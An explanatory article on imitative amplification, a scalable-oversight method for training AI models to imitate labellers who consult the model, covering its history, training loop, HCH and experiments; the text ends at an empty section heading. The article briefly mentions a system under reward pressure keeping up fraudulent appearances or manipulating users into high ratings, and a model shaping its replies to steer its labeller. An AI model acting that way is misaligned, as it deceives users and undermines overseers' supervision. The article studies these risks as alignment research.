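# Imitative amplification and the imitation of human labellers

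## What is imitative amplification, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Imitative amplification is a proposed method of training an AI model to answer questions that no single person can answer or check. A person answers a question with help from the current model, and developers train the model to copy the answer. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. Paul Christiano, who later led work at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), developed the idea in essays from 2015 onwards. It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people cannot reliably do or judge unaided.

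### Where training signals come from

A machine-learning model improves only against some measure of how well it is doing, and that measure, the training signal, has to come from somewhere. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, divided tasks by its source. Sometimes a program can supply an "algorithmic" signal, for instance by counting the score in a game of Go. More often the signal is "human": a person does the task while developers record the result, or judges the model's attempt. For tasks "beyond human scale", a person can do neither. Christiano and colleagues crossed this division with the two main ways of training a model, and gave an example of each combination:

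| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond-human signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning from correct answers** (supervised learning) | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| **Learning from rewards** (reinforcement learning) | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

They knew of no general method for the tasks in the last column. Economic policy, research at the frontier of a science and the security of a large computer network also belong in that column. One person cannot do such work, and cannot take in enough of what the system observes to judge whether it is acting well. Waiting for results helps little. Several years of growth figures might show whether an economic policy was good, but a model that received feedback only once every few years would learn very slowly.

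Developers who lack the right signal often substitute a short-term one that tends to go along with it, which turns a gap in ability into a safety problem. For example, they might reward a system for user satisfaction because it is easier to measure than long-term benefit to society. Satisfaction may be a decent guide at first, but Christiano and colleagues warned that a system under strong enough pressure to raise it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

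The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision. Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions. Imitative amplification mainly addresses the 2022 problem, because extra hours of supervision do not help someone who cannot tell a good transit plan from a bad one.

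### Demonstrations, ratings and losses

In imitation learning, a model learns to act as a demonstrator does. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record what people did in many situations and train the model to predict what the person did in each one. The people who supply these records, whether experts or crowdworkers, are the labellers. Imitation in this broad sense is very common. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images, and translation and transcription systems copy human translators and transcribers, although researchers seldom describe the work that way.

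In reinforcement learning, the model tries actions without a person's example to copy. Each action receives a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. The reward can be a game score or a prediction of how people would rate the output. To get that prediction, labellers rate a sample of the model's outputs, and developers fit a second model to predict the ratings. A model that learns perfectly from demonstrations gives the answer a person would have given, but one that learns perfectly from ratings may give an answer no person would have thought of, because it gives whichever answer a person would have scored highest.

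To measure how closely a model copies a labeller, developers use a loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets worse. Training adjusts the model to lower it. For behaviour cloning, the usual loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's answer. In a batch of blurry photographs that all look alike to the model, a labeller might call 90 per cent cats, while the model gives "cat" a probability of 50 per cent each time. The model's loss would be −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on each photograph. A model that gave "cat" a probability of 90 per cent each time would have an average loss of 0.325. No model could do better on this batch, because nothing in the photographs shows which tenth the labeller will not call cats.

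The gap between those two losses, 0.368, is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the labeller's answers and the model's. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With P for the labeller's probabilities and Q for the model's:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)] = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and otherwise its value can depend on their order. Here the labeller's probabilities weight the terms of the sum. Swapping the two distributions, so that the model's probabilities are the weights, gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 for the same pair. The order doesn't matter for a perfect copy, because the divergence is zero either way. If a model can copy a person only roughly, the order affects which rough copy counts as the best one.

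Demonstrations and ratings only work on tasks that labellers can do or judge. One response is to infer people's goals from their behaviour, through inverse reinforcement learning, and then have a capable system pursue those goals. Christiano and colleagues saw a serious obstacle to using this approach on tasks beyond human scale. The approach would require a model of human thinking accurate enough to predict what people would prefer without their mental limits. The available data could not identify the right model, because nobody observes people's true preferences.

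### The proposal

Imitative amplification makes the human labeller more capable rather than modelling human psychology. If M is the current model, Amp(M), short for amplification, is a person who answers questions with M's help. The person splits a hard question into subquestions (called decomposition in the literature), asks M each one, and combines the replies into an answer. Developers train M to produce that answer directly, and the person then uses the new M to answer harder questions. As long as a person working with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone, the model always has better answers to imitate. The idealised limit of this process is HCH, or "Humans Consulting HCH", an endless tree of people who consult perfect imitations of themselves.

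OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the company's announcement of the method, uses network security as its example. Nobody can manage every detail of a large network's defence, but a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also judge the smallest pieces, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method depends on people being able to do both. If a question can't be divided, or if its smallest pieces are still too hard, the labeller can't improve on the model's existing answer.

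In this loop, the standard for a good answer comes only from the labeller's decisions about how to divide a question and what to make of the subanswers, and those decisions usually mix facts with value judgements. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, learned in a similar cycle, in which a search procedure built on the current network found better moves and the network learned from them, but the rules of the game decided who had won. Christiano and colleagues deliberately left the standard to the labeller because they wanted the model to learn the goal while it learned to be competent. The usual alternative is to specify a reward first and then train a capable system to maximise it. But relying on labellers means that the model's standard for a good answer can be no sounder than their decisions.

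### How the idea developed

Christiano started from a simpler idea, an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. In *Against mimicry*, a post on his blog about controlling AI, he called this a "copycat". Its appeal was safety, because a system that does only what its user would do will not scheme to take over the world unless the user would. But many AI safety researchers had taken little interest in imitation because it seemed unable to exceed human ability. Christiano replied in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that this was not quite right, since the demonstrator can also use AI systems, and a person with such help might far exceed what people can do alone. He acknowledged that it was a big open question whether the approach could use all the AI ability available.

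Christiano worked out the reply in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, under the name "bootstrapping". The AI copies a person who has a collection of AI assistants, and the assistants learn in the same way. Someone demonstrating chess, for example, might want assistants that evaluate moves or pick out the key considerations in a position, and would then demonstrate those smaller jobs as well as the moves. He also explained that copying raises an unusual worry, which is whether the system will perform as well as the available technology allows. Most methods of controlling AI instead raise the question of whether a system will keep behaving as intended as its capabilities grow.

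When he wrote *Mimicry and meeting halfway* in September 2015, Christiano was weighing two approaches. A system could copy a human, or it could take whichever action a human overseer would rate most highly. He thought the approval approach suited systems too weak to fool the overseer, while copying suited systems powerful enough to imitate one. Both would need bootstrapping to reach very sophisticated behaviour. In the approval version, which he described in *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one smarter still. In January 2016 he named the ideal end point of the copying version HCH, a recursive acronym, after Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested he use one.

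The same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made "robust human imitation" one of the eight research areas in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They acknowledged Christiano's strong influence on this area. Their candidate objective was for a system to do what a trusted person would have done, given some time to think. They were unsure this would work for tasks such as designing a new type of jet engine, because a system copying an engineer might have to learn a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder than learning engineering. Christiano similarly thought that the difficulty of imitation, compared with doing a task by other means, was a bigger problem for mimicry than any limit to human-level performance.

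In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues turned the ideas in the essays into a working training procedure, Iterated Amplification, and tried it on five toy problems with a hand-written program in place of the labeller. They trained the model to predict the amplified labeller's output, which is behaviour cloning, but they presented this as a design decision that the framework did not require. The amplified labeller could instead define a reward for the model to maximise, and they suspected that many important applications would work that way. Iterated Amplification therefore covered two rather different methods. The distinction soon drew discussion, for instance around William_S (2019), *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*.

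Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the copying version its own name in 2020. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defined imitative amplification as iteratively training M to imitate Amp(M). It treated approval-based amplification, in which M learns to produce answers that a person consulting M would rate highly, as a different proposal. Hubinger cautioned that he had selected these versions for analysis and that their inventors might describe them differently. The distinction is useful because perfect copying leads to HCH, a very large group of people consulting one another, so an analyst can ask what such a group could do and whether it would be safe. If the group could not reproduce flashes of insight, for instance, and some hard problems required them, imitative amplification would fail on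 those problems.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists scalable oversight as a subject for research and cautions that its techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such a protocol in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether amplification and its relatives work on research tasks that are hard to supervise. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives no single current approach to alignment a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control.

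## How does the training work, step by step?

Imitative amplification alternates between two steps. A procedure produces better answers than the model can give alone, and then a loss is used to train the model to imitate those answers.

### Amp(M) and the imitation loss

In Amp(M), the labeller H answers a question with access to the model M. Hubinger's definition doesn't specify how H uses M, but H usually asks M subquestions one at a time, reading each reply before choosing the next. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the same procedure, with X as the model.

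If A is the answer that Amp(M) gives to a question Q, the imitation loss is

L(M) = average over questions Q drawn from D of −ln M(A | Q)

D is the question distribution, meaning which questions developers train the model on and how often each appears. M(A | Q) is the probability that M, working alone, assigns to answer A. The loss is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, except that the demonstrator had the model's help. *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, a technical proposal for combining two training methods, instead uses a measure of distance between two natural-language answers. With a suitable measure, a paraphrase of H's answer would produce a smaller loss than a wrong answer.

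M is both the model in training and H's assistant, so the loss could fall in two ways. M's answers could move towards H's, which is the aim, or M's replies to subquestions could change in a way that makes H more predictable. Hubinger warned that a model that took account of how its replies affect H might make them simpler, and so less useful. In the basic method, developers record H's answer first and treat it as fixed data while they adjust M.

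The assistant can also be a separate copy of M, called a target network, which developers update at intervals. Christiano and colleagues used a running average of M's weights over 1,000 training batches, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

### The loop and a worked example

As an algorithm, the method looks like this:

1. Start with a model M, which may answer at random.
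2. Draw a question Q from D.
3. Give Q to H, who puts subquestions to M and reads the replies.
4. Record H's final answer, A.
5. Train M to give A when it receives Q alone.
6. Go back to step 2 with the updated M.

Step 5 is distillation. H needed several calls to M to reach the answer, and M must now learn to reach it in one. M changes from one pass to the next, but H remains the same person, as Harth (2020) points out in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*.

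Suppose H can only split a list of numbers in half and add two numbers. The starting model, M₀, can "sum" a list of one number by repeating it. In each round of the training loop, the model learns to copy H perfectly.

In the first round, H receives the list 3, 5. H cuts it in half, asks M₀ for the sum of each half, gets 3 and 5, and writes 8. After enough examples of this kind, the new model, M₁, can sum any two numbers directly. In the second round, H receives 3, 5, 2, 7 and asks M₁ about each half. The replies are 8 and 9, so H writes 17, and M₂ learns to sum four numbers. The longest list that the model can handle doubles in every round:

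| Rounds completed | Longest list M can sum | Questions H asks per list | Additions H does per list | Additions needed without M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1 | 1,023 |
| k | 2^k | 2 | 1 | 2^k − 1 |

H's job in the tenth round is the same as in the first, except that the sums have a few more digits. H does not have to read the long lists, since a person can ask for "the sum of the first half" without looking at it. Christiano and colleagues built this into their method by separating a question from its context, which might be a hundred-page design document. H looks up small parts of the context when needed and does not have to read all of it.

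One of their five toy tasks, wildcard search, closely resembles the list example. The context is a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 strings of six binary digits. A question asks for the sum of the values of all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where each star can be either digit. H replaces the first star with 0, then with 1, asks M for the two sums and adds them. Once no stars remain, the pattern matches a single string, and H looks up its value. Christiano and colleagues call such a lookup a primitive question. Its correct answer comes from the context instead of from M, which is how facts about the context enter the process.

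The loop also works only if D includes the subquestions that H asks M, as well as the questions people care about. If D contained only questions about lists of 1,024 numbers, H would ask M about lists of 512, which M had never trained on, and the answers would be useless. Christiano and colleagues could choose a suitable D directly for their toy tasks. For realistic tasks, they left it to the system's designer to build one, starting from the interesting questions. The choice of D also affects how the model divides its limited capacity between kinds of question.

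Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe the same structure as a recursive algorithm. The base case is a set of easy tasks with known solutions. The recursive step is a set of human demonstrations of how to break a task into tasks one level easier. To multiply 384 by 19, for example, a model could split the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only single-digit multiplications and multiplications by ten remained.

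### The tree of people and its limit

If copying is perfect, each model gives exactly the answers that H gave with the previous model's help, so M_k = Amp(M_(k−1)). M₁ then behaves like H consulting M₀, and M₂ behaves like H consulting M₁, which amounts to H consulting people who each consult M₀. For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the second model's answer is the one that this tree would produce:

```
                 H: 17
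             /          \
        H: 8              H: 9
       /    \            /    \
   M₀: 3   M₀: 5     M₀: 2   M₀: 7
```

Each further round adds a level of people at the top and pushes the starting model, M₀, one level down. After k rounds of perfect copying, the model is equivalent to a tree of people k levels deep, with copies of M₀ at the leaves. When each person asks two questions, the tree has 2^k − 1 people and 2^k copies of M₀. At any moment, one person is answering one question with the help of one model that stands in for everything further down, so nobody has to assemble the tree.

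Small copying errors can multiply in a tree like this. Suppose that distillation makes 1 per cent of otherwise correct answers wrong in each round, that these errors are independent, and that H gets a sum right only when both replies are right. The share of correct sums after k rounds is then 0.99 raised to the power 2^k − 1, which is 93 per cent for lists of eight numbers, 73 per cent for lists of 32, and close to zero for lists of 1,024. Real errors need not be independent, and a model that has learned the general rule for addition would not lose accuracy at this rate. But Christiano and colleagues did observe a mild form of the effect. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at one depth than the model alone was at the depth below, because it needed several correct replies for each correct answer.

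With each round, the starting model moves further down the tree. The limit is HCH, an endless tree of people who consult copies of themselves. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), defined it through a person named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. In Hubinger's terms, HCH is a fixed point of amplification, a model for which M = Amp(M), although more than one model may satisfy that equation. At a fixed point, H's help no longer changes M's answers, so M has nothing more to learn from training.

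Hubinger states that imitative amplification leads to HCH only if training produces a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would require unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. No real system will meet those conditions, so HCH describes what the method aims at.

HCH has no starting model at the bottom, so the people in it have to make sure their questions get easier. The user Vaniver explained this in the comments on paulfchristiano's post. If every Hugh passes on his question unchanged, the chain goes on forever and no one does any work. If each Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest into simpler ones, the process can finish. Hugh could also note how many times a question has already been split, or reply that he could not make progress.

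Another commenter asked what a finite version could do, with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thought each. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days, or roughly three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass one another pointers to material. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was unconvinced, because a person can't become fluent even in calculus in one day. A large amount of total working time may achieve little if each piece of work has to fit into a single day.

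Christiano also defined a version that developers could build, written HCHᴾ, where P is a prediction algorithm. HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This is closer to what the training loop produces, because the person in the loop consults the imperfect model rather than the ideal tree. HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and Christiano suspected it would be less capable.

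### The 2018 implementation and the human predictor

The basic loop needs a person for every training example, and models often need millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the human predictor H′, to make the labeller's decisions. Their system runs four processes at the same time:

1. **Recording.** H answers questions from D with M's help, and the system stores every step as a transcript: (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₙ, Aₙ, A). Here Q₁ to Qₙ are H's subquestions, A₁ to Aₙ are M's replies, and A is H's final answer. The number of subquestions, n, is fixed in advance.
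2. **Training H′.** H′ learns to predict H's part of each transcript, which consists of the subquestions and the final answer.
3. **Generating examples.** H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with M's help. The system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. **Training M.** M learns to give those answers directly.

For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the transcript would contain the original question, a subquestion about 3 and 5, the reply 8, a subquestion about 2 and 7, the reply 9, and the final answer 17. H′ only has to learn to split a list in half and add two replies, which is much easier than summing a long list. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need far less data than M. In their experiments, tens of thousands of recorded decisions were enough.

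Since the four processes run in parallel, training has no separate rounds. At first M answers at random, so its answers to H's subquestions are often nonsense. H can still answer some questions without help, and M learns to copy those answers. H can then use M's simple answers to produce slightly better ones, which M also learns to copy. The amplified system remains modestly better than M as M continues to learn from it.

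H has to keep supplying new transcripts throughout training, and H′ has to keep learning from them, because H's decisions depend on M's replies, which change as M improves. In the 2018 experiments, the program that played the part of H answered "?" when the replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. Early transcripts would contain many such cases and few in which H combined two good replies. An H′ trained only on these early transcripts would have little basis for handling the better replies that came later, and M would keep learning from the mistakes H′ made.

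Saving human labour this way takes extra computation, because each new answer requires between three and ten calls to both M and H′. Christiano and colleagues reused each question-and-answer pair about ten times, which kept the total computation to roughly twice that of ordinary supervised learning.

Hubinger notes that developers could also save labour by letting M take H's place some of the time. They could do this for a fixed fraction of questions, or more often when M is confident. He considers the resulting procedure effectively the same. M would then have to split questions and combine replies, as well as answer questions. Evans and colleagues describe a single model that learns all three skills, since each turns one piece of text into another. If H handled one question in ten, the labeller's workload would fall by 90 per cent. A rule based on confidence has a weakness, though, because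 the mistakes M makes confidently are the least likely to reach a person.

### How the finished model reaches its answers

The pairs that M trains on contain no subquestions, so M can use any method that yields the right answers. In the list example, it might keep a running total from left to right, even though every answer it learned from came from cutting a list in half. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as an artefact that training discards, and they expect that the finished model will generally not follow the same procedure. A transcript of how H reached an answer may therefore be a poor guide to how M reaches it.

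They consider it important that the model can learn a faster method than working through the decomposition. People can often divide a problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately can be far less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. In all five toy tasks, a program that simply followed the decomposition down to the smallest pieces would have been inefficient. The model needs the decompositions only as a source of correct answers to learn from.

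A faster method does not always exist. A tree of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and Evans and colleagues point out that it is generally impossible to compress such a tree into a single call. Their multiplication example can also fail because a small, simple neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call, even from correct answers. In Harth's example, an HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play, but a trained model could not. Evans and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, using M alone where it is reliable and returning to the slower, amplified system for harder questions.

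### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

The loop closely resembles a method for learning games called expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network (the apprentice) learns to copy a slow program (the expert) that searches through possible continuations of a game. The apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice something better to copy. In imitative amplification, M is the apprentice and H working with M is the expert.

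Anthony and colleagues measured both halves of this cycle on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A network that had learned to copy a plain search played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by a network of this kind won 97 per cent of its games against the plain search. The guided search ran at half the speed, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent.

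They also identified two things that control how fast such a system learns: how much better the expert is than the current apprentice, and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. Progress in imitative amplification will likewise be slow if H adds little to what M can already do, or if M copies H badly.

The Hex experiments also point to a practical difference between a search program, which scores every available move, and a labeller, who usually writes down one answer. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on how often the search had explored each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent. But the second network was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, because its training penalised confusion between two similar moves less than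 a serious blunder. A model trained on single written answers doesn't get this information about which mistakes matter.

The larger difference is that games have an external objective. It is visible in the loss that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

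The first term trains the network's forecast of the result, v, to match the actual result, z, which the rules of the game score as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The middle term is an imitation loss, which trains the network's move probabilities, p, to match the search's probabilities, π. The last term discourages large weights. Imitative amplification keeps the middle term, with the labeller's answers in place of the search's probabilities, but has no equivalent of z. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

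This training has no outside check on H's answers. In the list example, if H always forgets to carry when adding, H will write 7 instead of 17 as the sum of 8 and 9. M can copy this mistake with a loss of zero, and every longer list that depends on such a sum will inherit it. In chess, a search that consistently misjudged positions would produce forecasts that did not match the results of actual games, and the first term of the loss would push the network to correct them.

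*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a post by Christiano, draws an analogy between amplification and AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that someone eventually wins a game of Go, even when both players make bad moves, and that this keeps the system's judgements tied to reality. Another commenter suggested that imitative amplification is also tied to reality, since at some point a person answers without consulting the model. Steiner replied that this was true of the training data but did not provide the same check during amplification. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

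## What have experiments shown?

Christiano and colleagues ran the whole training loop in 2018, but without people. Later experiments included people but left out other parts of the loop. The most recent work mostly leaves people out again and studies how language models divide tasks among copies of themselves.

### Five tasks with a program as the labeller

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn steadily from its own amplified answers when nothing outside the loop scored them. They chose five problems that ordinary algorithms can solve, which made the model's answers easy to check afterwards. In each task, the model received a set of facts and answered questions about them. A hand-written program acted as the labeller, H.

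| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 identical shuffles of 64 items? | Ask where it is after half the shuffles, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one of 64 variables, many of them defined in terms of two others? | Look up the definition and ask for the two values it needs | 6,000 |
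| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links separate two points in a network of 64? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

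The shortest-path task shows that H does not always have to break a question into smaller ones. To find the first point on a path, H asks M for a suggestion and then gets a second candidate, either another suggestion from M or a random neighbour. If both are valid next steps, H asks M about distances and keeps the candidate that seems closer. M's guesses improve because comparing two options is easier than finding the best one.

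For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification solved all five tasks with, at worst, a modest slowdown. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question, but a second machine generated the examples in parallel, so training took no longer in elapsed time. Both methods started with small problems and moved to larger ones as the model improved. OpenAI said at the time that the goal was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

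Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, at least 400 times fewer. Amplification needed so few because the human predictor, H′, generated M's training examples. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, because predicting a person's decisions might take a good language model.

These results show that the loop can be stable without an outside score, at least when H makes no mistakes. The program always split questions sensibly, combined replies correctly and got true answers whenever it looked up a fact. A person would sometimes make mistakes at each of these steps. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would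 produce.

### Arguments judged one step at a time

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied what it called factored cognition, in which a group of people works on a complex task and each person sees only a small part of it. Owain_Evans, one of the researchers, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to show whether amplification and related methods were viable.

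The best documented of these experiments, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), used film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely the claim in that step was to be true. In the main analysis, at least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

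The experiment covered 51 reviews, 49 of which had enough judgements at every step for the full analysis. Ought varied the length of the argument:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

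People who saw only part of an argument could catch most false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. This result depended on how Ought combined the judges' estimates. Ought decided this after seeing the data and chose the best settings separately for each row of results. Under a different reasonable setting, only 60 per cent of the claims that passed with the longer arguments were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not establish that the longer arguments worked better than the shorter ones, which matters because amplification relies on gains from adding levels.

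Many of the errors occurred because a short quotation could not convey the relevant information. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. The clues to their age were scattered through the review, so the second expert could not find a short quotation to correct the impression. True claims were similarly hard to support when a reviewer praised a film through two paragraphs of description without calling it good.

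Ought's experiment tested whether people can check small steps. Ought employees, who had read the whole review and knew the right answer, had already split the question into those steps. In amplification, the labeller has to find a useful way to split a question without knowing the answer, which is probably harder.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, then combined human labellers with a language model on a realistic task, summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

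Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to copy. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the team used these comparisons for reinforcement learning. At the higher levels, labellers worked from the model's summaries, so they could supervise the summary of a book they had never read. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

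To test how well models summarise books, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15 per cent received a 5. Some human summaries also received these scores, but human summaries scored much higher on average. The model's summaries contained many of the important events, though they often read like a list.

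Copying accounted for only part of this performance. The largest model did significantly better with reinforcement learning than with behaviour cloning alone, although the reinforcement learning also used more data. In a fairer test on single passages, Wu and colleagues found that 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better than demonstrations alone. Comparisons also took labellers a third as long as demonstrations. The project is therefore better evidence for dividing up a task than for copying people's answers.

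Ratings for whole-book summaries were lower than ratings for the individual steps, because mistakes from every level accumulated. Training on the whole tree gave no clear benefit over training on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The instructions to labellers may have contributed. Labellers judged each summary against the text directly below it in the tree, which was usually the model's own work, rather than against the book, so a labeller at the top would not have seen that a passage summary had got the plot wrong. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labellers consult the original might have helped, but this would have complicated the work and involved more text than their models could read.

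The book-summarization experiment left out two parts of imitative amplification. Labellers did not choose how to divide the book, since the program always cut it the same way. The team also never trained a model to summarize a book in one step, which would have required one that could read the whole book at once.

### Models that call copies of themselves

Models can now take in much longer texts. GPT-5, released in 2025, can read 272,000 tokens, more than many novels contain. But its answers get worse as the text gets longer, especially when a question depends on most of the text. This has given researchers a new reason to split tasks up.

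In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a model's input text in a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The model begins with little more than the text's length and a short extract. It writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls, which return answers for it to combine. This is close to the amplification step, with the model in the labeller's place. The model does not always call exact copies of itself, since GPT-5 mostly sent its questions to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

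Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the system could make. At depth 0 the model can write code but cannot call another model. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths those models can call others. The table gives scores out of 100 on two of their tests. One requires comparing pairs of entries in a long list, and the other consists of questions about large collections of computer code.

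| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, computer code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs of entries | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, computer code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from the programming environment, before the model delegates anything. Further levels of calls helped GPT-5 greatly on the first test, where the work grows with the square of the list's length, but made Qwen3-Coder worse on the second. Zhang and colleagues traced this to Qwen3-Coder's frequent programming errors, which spread when each call could make further calls. In a partial replication with two other models, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) also found that one level of calls helped on complex tasks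 but a second reduced accuracy. In one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Evidently, an amplified system has to be fairly reliable at each step before adding steps helps.

The way a model splits a problem also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent alone and 50.6 per cent when it could call copies of itself. With written hints on how to decompose the problems, it solved 65.6 per cent. On the mathematics problems, the calls without hints cut the success rate from 26 to 5.6 per cent, and the hints raised it to 32 per cent. The hints are the closest these experiments come to a labeller's contribution. The results suggest that good advice about decomposition can help more than the ability to delegate.

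Researchers have also trained models to delegate better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up tasks, and its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28 per cent. This resembles the training of H′, except that the demonstrator is another model. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes similar training on chains of made-up tasks, in which a program supplies the answers to the subquestions. In both cases the model learns to coordinate better but not to answer the whole question directly, so it still makes its calls each time it is used.

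### Models trained on their own slower reasoning

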